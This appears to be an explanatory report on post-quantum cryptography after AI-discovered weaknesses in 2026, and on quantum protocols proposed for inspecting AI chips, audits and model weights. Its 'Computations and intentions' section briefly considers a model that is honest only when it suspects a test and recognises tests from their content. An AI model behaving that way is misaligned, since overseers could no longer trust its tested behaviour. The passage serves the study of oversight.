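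A strong AES key doesn't protect data if an attacker can recover the key from the key exchange. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted transfer of model weights today, including the public keys sent at the start, and store it until a quantum computer exists. The eavesdropper could then use Shor's algorithm to recover the AES key and decrypt the weights. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a US government press release warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they have a quantum computer.

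If attackers record encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, the harm depends on how long the data stay sensitive. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes that intelligence agencies have secrets to keep for 75 years or more, but doubts that anyone will care about his old Amazon purchases. Model weights probably lose their value quickly, since a thief who recorded a 2026 model and decrypted it in 2033 would have a very outdated one. Users' medical and legal conversations with a chatbot would still be sensitive.

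Signatures are different, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to get malicious software past a check that a server makes today. Signed logs are an exception, because an auditor may rely on their signatures years later. By then, someone who has recovered the signing key could write a false log and sign it as if it were old. Chips are also a problem, since a data centre may still be using them when the attack becomes possible.

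### Lattice-based standards

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and replaces factoring and discrete logarithms with problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattice problems, which concern grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

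The main lattice problem, learning with errors, is to solve linear equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is x = 2 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17. Then 3x + 4y is 26, which leaves a remainder of 9. The owner of the secret adds a small random error and publishes the equation as 3x + 4y = 10. Two exact equations would be enough to find x and y. But when there are hundreds of unknowns and the equations contain errors, the usual method of eliminating unknowns by combining equations also combines the errors, until they hide the answer.

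A general system of 512 equations with 512 unknowns has 262,144 coefficients. The smallest version of ML-KEM has the same number of unknowns, but only 1,024 numbers are needed to describe its coefficients. They are arranged in four blocks of 256 rows, and each row in a block is the previous row shifted by one place, with a sign change for the number that wraps around. This arrangement, called a structured lattice, makes encryption faster and keys smaller, but it could also help an attacker. Until recently, the most practical attacks did not use this structure.

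### Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure, two weeks after sharing drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the research.

For a fixed number of blocks, the attack's running time is n raised to a power proportional to log n, where n is the length of a row in each block. This running time is called quasi-polynomial because it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. This asymptotic result describes how the running time grows as n becomes very large, and it can hold even for an algorithm that is impractical at every size people use.

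The table shows how this can happen by comparing two hypothetical attacks, an exponential one that takes 2^(n/2) steps and a quasi-polynomial one that takes n^(20 log₂ n) steps. Neither formula is an estimate for a real attack.

| n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |
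| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² steps | 2³⁹²⁰ steps |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256. Their more secure versions add blocks instead of lengthening the rows, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack becomes the better one. Adding blocks also increases the exponent in the attack's running time.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation, and no one can come close to running those either. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need.

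The result still weakens the case for structured lattices. Cryptographers had assumed that the structure gave attackers no significant help, but it does for large n. CIRG expects improvements soon, and the important question is whether they will reduce the resources an attack needs at n = 256. Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, though it still considers the two standards among the strongest available. Separately from Anthropic's work, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices.

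Confidence in unstructured lattices rose instead. Anthropic reported finding no better quantum or classical attack on them, and three of its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for their security. A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence when outsiders know how thorough it was, so CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each.

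The group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It recommended using the highest security level that each application can support and designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one such alternative for key exchange: HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes.

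Another recommendation was to combine two schemes, so that an attacker has to break both. The most widely available combination pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme. The elliptic-curve scheme protects against a classical attack on ML-KEM, but it gives little extra protection against a quantum attack because Shor's algorithm would break it.

### The attack on HAWK

AI has also weakened a post-quantum scheme without a quantum computer. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography managed the project.

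The model found a hidden symmetry, a way of mapping HAWK's lattice onto itself. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the symmetry reduced the expected number of steps in an attack from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to regain its intended security. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

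Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't apply to other lattice schemes. Such failures aren't unusual either, since human researchers had earlier broken SIKE, another candidate, in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack was new because it took so little expertise and time.

The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. That form scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, and the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it is no threat to real systems. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to check it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that experts have to check the argument for this attack because it is too slow to run, whereas anyone can run the HAWK attack against the weaker version of HAWK and see whether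 it recovers the key.

### The December 2026 disclosures

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the affected algorithms, but judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

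The NSA also told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the accompanying guidance, under which operators should record where they use algorithms outside the agency's approved lists, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Operators that can't yet upgrade may use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, and sometimes 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken. The guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported.

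In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

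Outside experts have tried to infer more from the guidance. Valsorda thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or significantly weaker than expected. He also thinks the attack is classical, because a quantum attack would be a pressing threat only if quantum hardware had also improved sharply, and the agencies did not mention any such improvement.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that experts had rated the 256-bit curve P-256 as roughly equal to 3,072-bit RSA. Yet the guidance allows even 2,048-bit RSA, but not P-256, for old equipment. The reason may be innocent, since some old software can use only 2,048-bit RSA, whereas software that supports P-256 usually supports P-384 too. But Google's Chrome browser will also soon stop trusting P-256 for the certificates used to verify other certificates, while still trusting 2,048-bit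 RSA for them. This makes Valsorda's inference plausible, but neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed it.

### Migration deadlines

NIST's official plan is *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030. NIST will then discourage their use but still permit it. An executive order of June 2026 sets separate deadlines for federal agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to migrate over several years but have now brought their migrations forward.

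| Deadline | Organisations | Requirement or plan |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Operators of national security systems | A deadline in the NSA's own post-quantum rules |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2030 | Federal agencies | Post-quantum key exchange for the most important systems |
| 2031 | Federal agencies | Post-quantum signatures for the most important systems |
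| 2035 | Federal agencies | Finish the whole migration |

NIST's standards will no longer allow the old algorithms after 2035, but that date may soon change. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is preparing a faster timetable.

Key exchange is the easier part. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. An AI company can therefore protect new transfers of weights fairly quickly, but not transfers that someone has already recorded.

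Signatures take longer to replace because a computer stays vulnerable as long as it accepts any old key. Keys inside chips are even harder to replace, because most security chips older than a couple of years support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, according to Garrett. He estimates that physically extracting a key from such a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 mathematically costs more than that, a P-256 key in a chip is still safer than a quantum-resistant key on a disk. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, because they don't know how much breaking P-256 would cost.

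A company can change its software in months, but a processor used for attestation may have no way to adopt a new signature scheme. An inspector who plans to rely on signed statements from AI chips in the 2030s would need post-quantum signatures in the chips that companies are buying now. The NSA warns more generally that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could force costly hardware replacement later.

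### AI and quantum hardware as threats to encryption

Some security experts now say that AI could threaten encryption before quantum computers do. In one sense it already has, because AI models have found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, while no existing quantum computer comes close to running Shor's algorithm on real keys. But a mathematical weakness can be far from a practical attack.

Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with the best publicly known classical method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but at 10¹⁸ steps per second that attack would run for 40,000 years. An attack with 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks at the same speed. The public statements are compatible with attacks that need very different numbers of steps, and the phrase "immediate and widespread" does not rule out an attack that only a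 few rich organisations could afford.

Several experts have urged calm. According to Soghoian, the former NSA official Rob Joyce says people are reading too much into the advisories, which describe a strategic priority and not an emergency. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration could take important systems offline.

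Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, and their decision to finish in months a migration they had expected to take years suggests more concern than the word "calm" implies. The most reasonable reading is that the attacks are not yet practical for most adversaries but could become so before the early 2030s, when a quantum computer might break the same encryption. If so, AI threatens some deployed encryption sooner than quantum computers do. Only a small group can check this, and it may not apply to RSA.

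AI is also bringing the quantum threat to encryption closer. Żarski and colleagues describe an open competition to improve the main step in Shor's attack on one elliptic curve. Entries are scored by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of resource-intensive gates. By late July 2026, partly with AI's help, the best entry's score was less than half that of the reference circuit, though some resources are counted differently for the two circuits.

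For now, moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA protects against both the undisclosed weaknesses and Shor's algorithm. AI systems might find a practical attack on those standards too, and secrecy could make it harder for the public to judge that risk. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI research on cryptography and a right to see significant findings first. Google had reportedly halted most of its work in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Such limits could keep dangerous methods from spreading, but foreign laboratories would not have to follow them. A long pause would also mean fewer public attempts to break the new standards, and cryptographers trust a scheme largely because many such attempts have failed.

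## Quantum protocols proposed for verifying and overseeing AI

Inspectors often have to check an AI company's claims about where its chips are, what they ran, or whether it deleted a model it had borrowed. Cryptographers have designed quantum protocols that can get trustworthy answers to questions like these from an untrusted machine. Almost all of these protocols were for other purposes, such as banking and cloud computing, and ordinary tools can already do most of the checks an AI inspector needs.

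### Checking a quantum computer's answers

A customer who rents a quantum computer may be unable to check its answers. It is easy to check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but hard to check a calculated energy for a large molecule. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) gave the first protocol that lets an ordinary computer check any efficient quantum computation by exchanging messages with a single quantum computer.

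The protocol builds on an older method that turns the claim "this computation outputs yes" into a claim about energy. If the claim is true, some state of n qubits has low energy, and if it is false, every state has a higher energy. Measuring each qubit either directly or after a Hadamard gate is enough to estimate the energy. The customer can't make these measurements, so it relies on the server, which might invent the results. Mahadev's protocol makes the server commit to a state without learning which measurement the customer wants for each qubit.

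1. For a qubit that needs a Hadamard measurement, the customer sends two functions, f₀ and f₁, with the same set of outputs. Each output y comes from one input x₀ to f₀ and one input x₁ to f₁. Finding both inputs is infeasible without a secret called a trapdoor, which the customer keeps.
2. The server applies f₀ where the qubit is 0 and f₁ where it is 1, using a superposition of inputs. It measures the output and sends y to the customer. This leaves the state α₀|0⟩|x₀⟩ + α₁|1⟩|x₁⟩.
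3. In some runs, chosen at random, the customer asks the server to measure this state directly, and checks that the result contains an input that gives y.
4. In the other runs, the server applies Hadamard gates before measuring, and reports a bit b and a string d. The customer flips b if x₀ and x₁ differ in an odd number of the places where d has a 1.

For example, 011 and 110 differ in the first and third places. If d is 100, it marks one of those places, so the customer flips b. The server can't find both x₀ and x₁, so it can't tell whether the customer will flip b and can't control the result.

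For a qubit that needs a direct reading, the customer sends two functions with no outputs in common, then uses the trapdoor to work out the qubit's value from y alone. The server can't tell the two kinds of function apart.

The guarantee assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve the general, unstructured form of learning with errors. The recent AI-discovered attack on structured lattices does not affect this form. Mahadev's protocol needs a somewhat stronger assumption than ordinary lattice encryption, because its errors must be much smaller relative to the other numbers. According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a cheating server can fool the customer in a single run with probability at most 3/4. Fifty runs in a row would reduce that probability to less than one in a million. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum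 computation* (2019) removes the back-and-forth after a setup phase and makes the probability of error negligible.

Nobody appears to have run the full protocol on hardware. The server needs an extra register for each qubit to hold the inputs x₀ and x₁. If the learning-with-errors problem had 500 unknowns of 12 bits each, the register would take 6,000 logical qubits, and a secure version would probably need more.

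*Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) describes the purpose of Mahadev's protocol as letting customers outsource work to quantum servers. Mahadev did not propose it for AI, but an AI developer could use it to check quantum simulations of molecules before training a chemistry model on them.

The protocol would be a poor way to check ordinary AI training. The company would have to run the training on a quantum computer, where each operation costs roughly 10¹³ times as much. The customer would also have to send functions for every qubit of a state that records the whole computation, so the customer's work would grow with the length of the training run. An inspector could do much less work by rerunning a random sample of training steps on trusted chips.

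### Randomness for unpredictable audits

Rerunning a sample deters cheating only if the company can't predict which steps the inspector will choose. Predictability is also a problem for visits to data centres. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips, lists "periodic" inspections as one option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice so that companies can't move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

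An inspector can get random numbers from dice or, as Aaronson and Hung (2023) mention in *Certified Randomness from Quantum Supremacy*, from a Geiger counter next to some radioactive material. Certified randomness is for cases where other people don't trust the source. A company may suspect the inspector of singling it out, or the public may suspect the inspector of choosing the date in advance and warning the company.

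In Aaronson and Hung's protocol, a client sends random quantum circuits to a remote quantum computer and asks for samples of their outputs within a short time. Each circuit makes some outcomes more likely than others, and a quantum computer tends to return the likely ones. For n qubits, the score is 2ⁿ times the average ideal probability of the returned outcomes, minus 1. A perfect quantum computer scores about 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A classical computer could also score high by simulating the circuits, which could let its operator know the answers in advance, but the simulation would take too long. A fast, high-scoring response is therefore evidence that the outcomes came from quantum measurements, which even the operator can't predict.

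In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this over the internet on a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine. They collected 30,010 samples at an average of 2.15 seconds each, while the Frontier supercomputer would need about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. They checked 1,522 samples on four supercomputers and got a score of 0.32, just above their threshold of 0.3. This check would take all of Frontier about 42 hours. The experiment certified 71,313 random bits, about 4% of the bits that the quantum computer returned.

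That rate of about one bit per second is enough for many audits. Choosing one data centre out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and choosing 100 training steps out of a million takes about 2,000 bits, or roughly half an hour.

Security is a bigger problem, because the certificate assumes that a dishonest provider has at most four times Frontier's computing power and can only run the circuits honestly or simulate them with known methods. Against a provider with six times Frontier's power, the same data would certify practically no randomness. AI companies own some of the world's largest computers, so a provider secretly working with one of them might have that much power. The researchers say these limits rule out immediate use in production.

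Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) reported a later experiment in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*. They used 64 qubits of Quantinuum's Helios and sent the instructions for the final measurement only after the machine had prepared the state. This would leave a cheater about 30 milliseconds for the simulation instead of two seconds. The score rose to 0.586.

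*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certificates based on extrapolating from small circuits to large ones can't be trusted, since a dishonest provider could fake the small results. This objection is weaker for these two experiments, because the researchers calculated the scores for the full-sized circuits. But someone could still find a faster way to simulate those circuits, as happened with IBM's first advantage claim of 2026.

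The theory also rests on what *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (August 2026) calls a non-standard assumption. The security of an alternative protocol by Yamakawa and Zhandry depended on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which was unproved until November. That protocol still treats a hash function as if it were perfectly random and would need a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

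Aaronson and Hung suggest using certified randomness in financial and electoral audits, so applying it to AI companies is a small extension. But a classical method is usually good enough. The inspector and the company each choose a secret number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. They then reveal the numbers, and the sum determines what the inspector checks. The result is unpredictable if either of them chose at random. The company could refuse to reveal its number after seeing the inspector's, but the inspector can treat a refusal as grounds for a full inspection. Certified randomness would be more useful if the public suspected the inspector and the company of colluding, though a public lottery draw with several independent participants would also address that.

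### Locating AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but officials cannot reliably locate a chip after its sale. In November 2026 the Senate was considering including the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the toughest option in the bill would require a chip to respond to location signals. According to one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia representatives said privately that the company could do this.

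The classical method measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that such methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, need no new hardware, and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. GPS is more accurate, but anyone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls.

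Signal delays can also give a misleading location. Regulators can limit a chip's possible distance more tightly by assuming normal internet speeds rather than the speed of light, but a smuggler with a fast private fibre line could then make the chip seem closer than it is. The method also relies on a private key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could put it in another device at an approved location and have that device answer instead.

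Quantum position verification is meant to prove a device's location without a secret key. Two verifiers, one on each side of the claimed location, each send a string of random bits, timed to arrive together, and one of them also sends a qubit. The two strings determine how the device must measure the qubit, and the device must immediately send the result to both verifiers.

If the verifiers sent only classical messages, two accomplices could cheat by standing on either side of the claimed location. Each would copy the nearer verifier's message, forward it to the other accomplice, and compute the right answer in time. But they can't copy the qubit, and the accomplice who intercepts it doesn't yet know how to measure it.

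However, the accomplices can still cheat if they share enough entangled particles. Entanglement lets them start processing the qubit jointly before they exchange the verifiers' strings, and they then need only a single exchange of ordinary messages to work out the answers. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* that this makes unconditional security impossible. Designers therefore try to make the attack require far more quantum resources than the honest device does.

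| Experiment | Distance | Result | Limit on attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* | 2 km between verifiers | Accurate to within 75 m | Limited number of entangled qubits per round |
| Kavuri and colleagues | 195 m between verifiers | Region 2.47 times shorter than the best classical method allows | Very weak entanglement |
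| Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* | About 60 m from verifier to device | Position certified after 22 minutes of data | Same attack in every round, with limited computation |

The 2-kilometre experiment shows how hard it is to keep attackers at a disadvantage. By the researchers' formula, an attack on a protocol with n challenge bits needs at least about n/4 − 5 entangled qubits per round. With the 40 bits they used, that minimum is only about five qubits. The device looked up each measurement in a random table with 2⁴⁰ entries, which filled a terabit of memory. Raising the minimum to ten qubits would take 60 challenge bits and a table a million times larger. Kon and colleagues' design can replace the table with a hash function, but its security proof then assumes that attackers have limited computing power.

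The Helios randomness experiment suggests a way to verify a device's location using only classical messages, but the device would have to be a quantum computer. With a response time of 30 milliseconds, this method could locate the device only to within 4,500 kilometres.

None of these researchers proposed their method for AI chips. Kon and colleagues come closest, mentioning export controls, treaty inspections and secure computing. Kavuri and colleagues suggest using theirs for banks and power grids.

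The main problem for AI chips is that the protocol locates only the device that measures the qubit. A smuggler could leave that device in an approved data centre and ship the graphics processors elsewhere. Preventing this would require either visits from an inspector or a secure link between the device and each processor, which would again rely on a private key in the chip. Export controls also rarely depend on which building a chip is in, and the cheaper delay method can usually show whether a chip is in a forbidden country, except near borders.

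### Deleting and copy-protecting model weights

A developer might lend a model to an outside evaluator and later want proof that the evaluator has deleted it. The evaluator can't prove this with ordinary files, because it could have kept a copy. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) showed that quantum information makes such proof possible for encrypted data.

The sender prepares some qubits as 0 or 1, and others as 0 or 1 followed by a Hadamard gate. The first group hides the message and the second lets the sender check the deletion, but the holder doesn't know which is which. To delete the message, the holder applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, measures them all, and returns the results. This erases the message and gives the right answers for the check qubits. A holder who had read every qubit directly would have to guess those answers. With 20 check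 qubits, all the guesses would be right about one time in a million.

After a valid deletion, the holder can't read the message even with the decryption key. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) extends this to many common kinds of encryption, and its guarantee holds even if the holder later gets unlimited computing power. The original scheme's only quantum operations are preparing and measuring single qubits, which current technology can do, but the holder has to store the qubits until the deletion.

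A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Holevo's bound, encoding all of them takes at least that many qubits, about 160 billion times as many as Helios has. Check qubits and error correction would add more. A scheme that used 128 qubits per bit would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (October 2026) calls existing schemes of one important type significantly inefficient and aims to use only a fixed number of qubits per bit, but the total would still be at least 1.6 × 10¹³.

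Encrypting the weights with AES and encoding only the 256-bit key is far more practical. This would take a few hundred logical qubits, and the encrypted weights would be an ordinary two-terabyte file. If the holder deleted the key without reading it, the file would be useless for as long as AES remained secure. The guarantee would no longer hold against someone with unlimited computing power, who could keep the file and try every key. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a similar limit for schemes in which the sender sends only classical messages, since nobody can force the holder to delete them.

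Encoding only the key therefore helps when the holder isn't supposed to use the model yet. A regulator could keep an encrypted copy for emergencies and later prove that it had never opened the copy. The qubits might have to last for months, whereas the Helios randomness experiment kept its state intact for about 0.9 seconds.

It doesn't help an evaluator who needs to run the model. Running it on graphics processors requires ordinary, decrypted weights, which the evaluator can copy. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), the deletion proposal most closely related to AI, describes a way to avoid this. A quantum server computes on encrypted data without decrypting them, then proves that it has deleted them. The paper cites machine-learning classification as a use for computing on encrypted data. But running a large model this way would add the overhead of computing on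 encrypted data to the already enormous overhead of a quantum computer.

Copy protection, which Scott Aaronson introduced in 2009, would turn a program into a quantum state that a user can run but not duplicate. A related idea, secure key leasing, lets the owner take back the ability to run a program. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) contrasts such leasing with certified deletion, which takes back access to data.

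Researchers have designed copy protection for small functions, such as checking a password, decrypting a message or signing a file. *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (2023) cites a proof that any function can be protected if users can't learn it from its outputs, but the proof relies on an idealised component that nobody knows how to build in general. Neural networks may not meet that condition, since developers routinely train one model to imitate another from its answers. A copy-protected network would also have to run on a quantum computer.

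For now, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators send queries. Evaluators who need to examine the weights can work on the developer's premises or use secure chips that store the decryption key and do not release it. These methods rely on trusted people or hardware, but they work on models as large as those in use today.

### Searching for inputs that make a network fail

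Safety testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, such as a slightly altered road sign that a car's vision system misreads. Grover's algorithm seems well suited to this because it could search N possible inputs with about √N runs of the model. If it finds no such input after enough repetitions, there probably isn't one among the N.

There are usually far too many possible inputs even for Grover's search. If a tester may raise, lower or leave alone each of the 784 pixels in a small image, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images, and the search would take about 10¹⁸⁷ runs. A 20-token chatbot prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which would take about 10⁵⁰ runs.

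With the overhead estimated earlier, Grover's search is slower than a classical search below about 10²⁶ possible inputs, which is the number that 86 yes-or-no features produce. Searching that many inputs takes about 10¹³ runs of the network. A network with a million weights needs about two million operations per run, so at 20,000 logical operations per second the search would take over 30 million years.

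Classical testers have a further advantage because they can use the network's internals instead of treating it as a black box. They can calculate which changes to the input would increase the error most and try those first. This often finds a failure quickly, but not finding one doesn't prove that the network has no failures.

A proof is possible for networks built from ReLU units, each of which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Once a tester fixes which units are on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can find its worst case. But 100 undecided units have 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) proposes using a quantum computer, or a quantum annealer (a more specialized machine for optimization), to choose among the patterns. A classical computer then solves the linear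 problem and adds constraints that narrow the next choice.

The researchers designed this method specifically for neural networks, tested it on both kinds of quantum hardware, and called it the first of its kind. But nobody has proved that it is faster than good classical verification software, which also uses the network's structure to rule out many patterns at once. Its certificate would cover only small changes to one particular input. For a chatbot, it is also hard to define a failure precisely enough for a quantum or classical computer to search for it.

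### Quantum key distribution

An inspector also needs secure communication, for example to receive measurements from a data centre. Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties create a shared secret key by sending qubits, usually as pulses of light. The sender encodes random bits, applying a Hadamard gate to some of them at random. The receiver guesses which ones, and the two later keep only the bits for which the guess was right. An eavesdropper who intercepts, measures and resends every qubit also has to guess, which causes errors in about a quarter of the kept bits. If the sender and receiver compare 100 of the kept bits, the chance of seeing no errors is about 3 in 10 trillion.

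Quantum key distribution (QKD) is already sold commercially. Its main attraction is that the secrecy of the key doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard, so an eavesdropper who recorded the exchange could not recover the key later with a better algorithm or a quantum computer. This has mattered more since AI systems found weaknesses in deployed cryptography in 2026.

Security agencies still advise against relying on it. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* lists five limitations:

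- QKD can't confirm who sent the qubits, so it still needs ordinary signatures or keys shared in advance.
- It needs special equipment and dedicated connections, which are hard to upgrade or patch.
- Networks often need trusted relay stations, which add costs and give insiders more opportunities to steal keys.
- Real devices can be less secure than the theory, and researchers have attacked commercial systems.
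- An attacker can stop the exchange just by disturbing the line.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. Its *Quantum networking technologies* rules out support for QKD in government and military systems and advises other organisations not to rely on it alone. Both agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report*, an independent study for the British government, is more favourable, describing QKD as a useful step towards quantum networks.

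The authentication problem is less serious for recorded data, because breaking the signature scheme ten years later would not reveal the key. The British agency also says that no quantum technique provides authentication, but *Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* (Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues, 2025) proposes using position verification to authenticate QKD messages. This would confirm which building a message came from, which is enough only if the right people control that building.

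QKD also produces keys too slowly to protect a large model on its own. The strongest encryption method uses one key bit for every bit of data, so at a million key bits per second, a trillion-weight model would take about six months to send. In practice, users would combine a short QKD key with AES, and the security of the weights would still depend on AES. A company worried about future attacks on key exchange could get much of the same protection by combining two post-quantum schemes based on different mathematical problems, or by sending an AES key by courier.

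### Computations and intentions

Suppose an inspector could confirm which weights ran on which chips, where and when they ran, and what answer they produced. A model that is always honest would pass these checks, and so would one that is honest only when it suspects a test. The checks don't cover what the weights would do in other situations, which is where the two models differ.

Mahadev's protocol checks an exact claim, such as "this circuit outputs yes". Nobody knows how to write "this model intends to help its users" as such a claim. Searching for failures gets a little closer to checking intent because it examines behaviour. But someone still has to define which behaviour counts as a failure, and a bad answer can come from a mistake as easily as from a bad goal.

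Confirming which model ran is still useful to people who study a model's aims, because after examining one set of weights closely, they need to know that the company didn't deploy another. Unpredictable audits can also help, since a model that can't tell which conversations people will review is less able to behave well only in those. But dice would be random enough for this, and no source of randomness helps if the model can recognise a test from its content.

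## Whether quantum computing changes the alignment problem

Verification protocols can confirm what an AI system computed, but alignment concerns what the system is trying to do. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019) argued that quantum computing would do little for alignment, because quantum computers speed up tasks that people can already define precisely, and nobody can yet define alignment precisely. The conclusion has held up well, but one assumption behind it is out of date because AI companies now monitor what happens inside their models.

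### The argument step by step

1. Research on a computing problem usually begins with a precise statement of it. Solutions follow, at first only in theory, then in slow programs and finally in practical ones. In chess this took from 1950, when Claude Shannon published a paper on computer play, to 1997, when IBM's Deeper Blue beat the world champion.
2. Alignment research is still at the beginning. Researchers have formalised parts of the problem, such as inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, but they have no agreed statement of the whole.
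3. Quantum computing helps at the later stages. Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which it had shown anyone how to formalise a problem of this sort.
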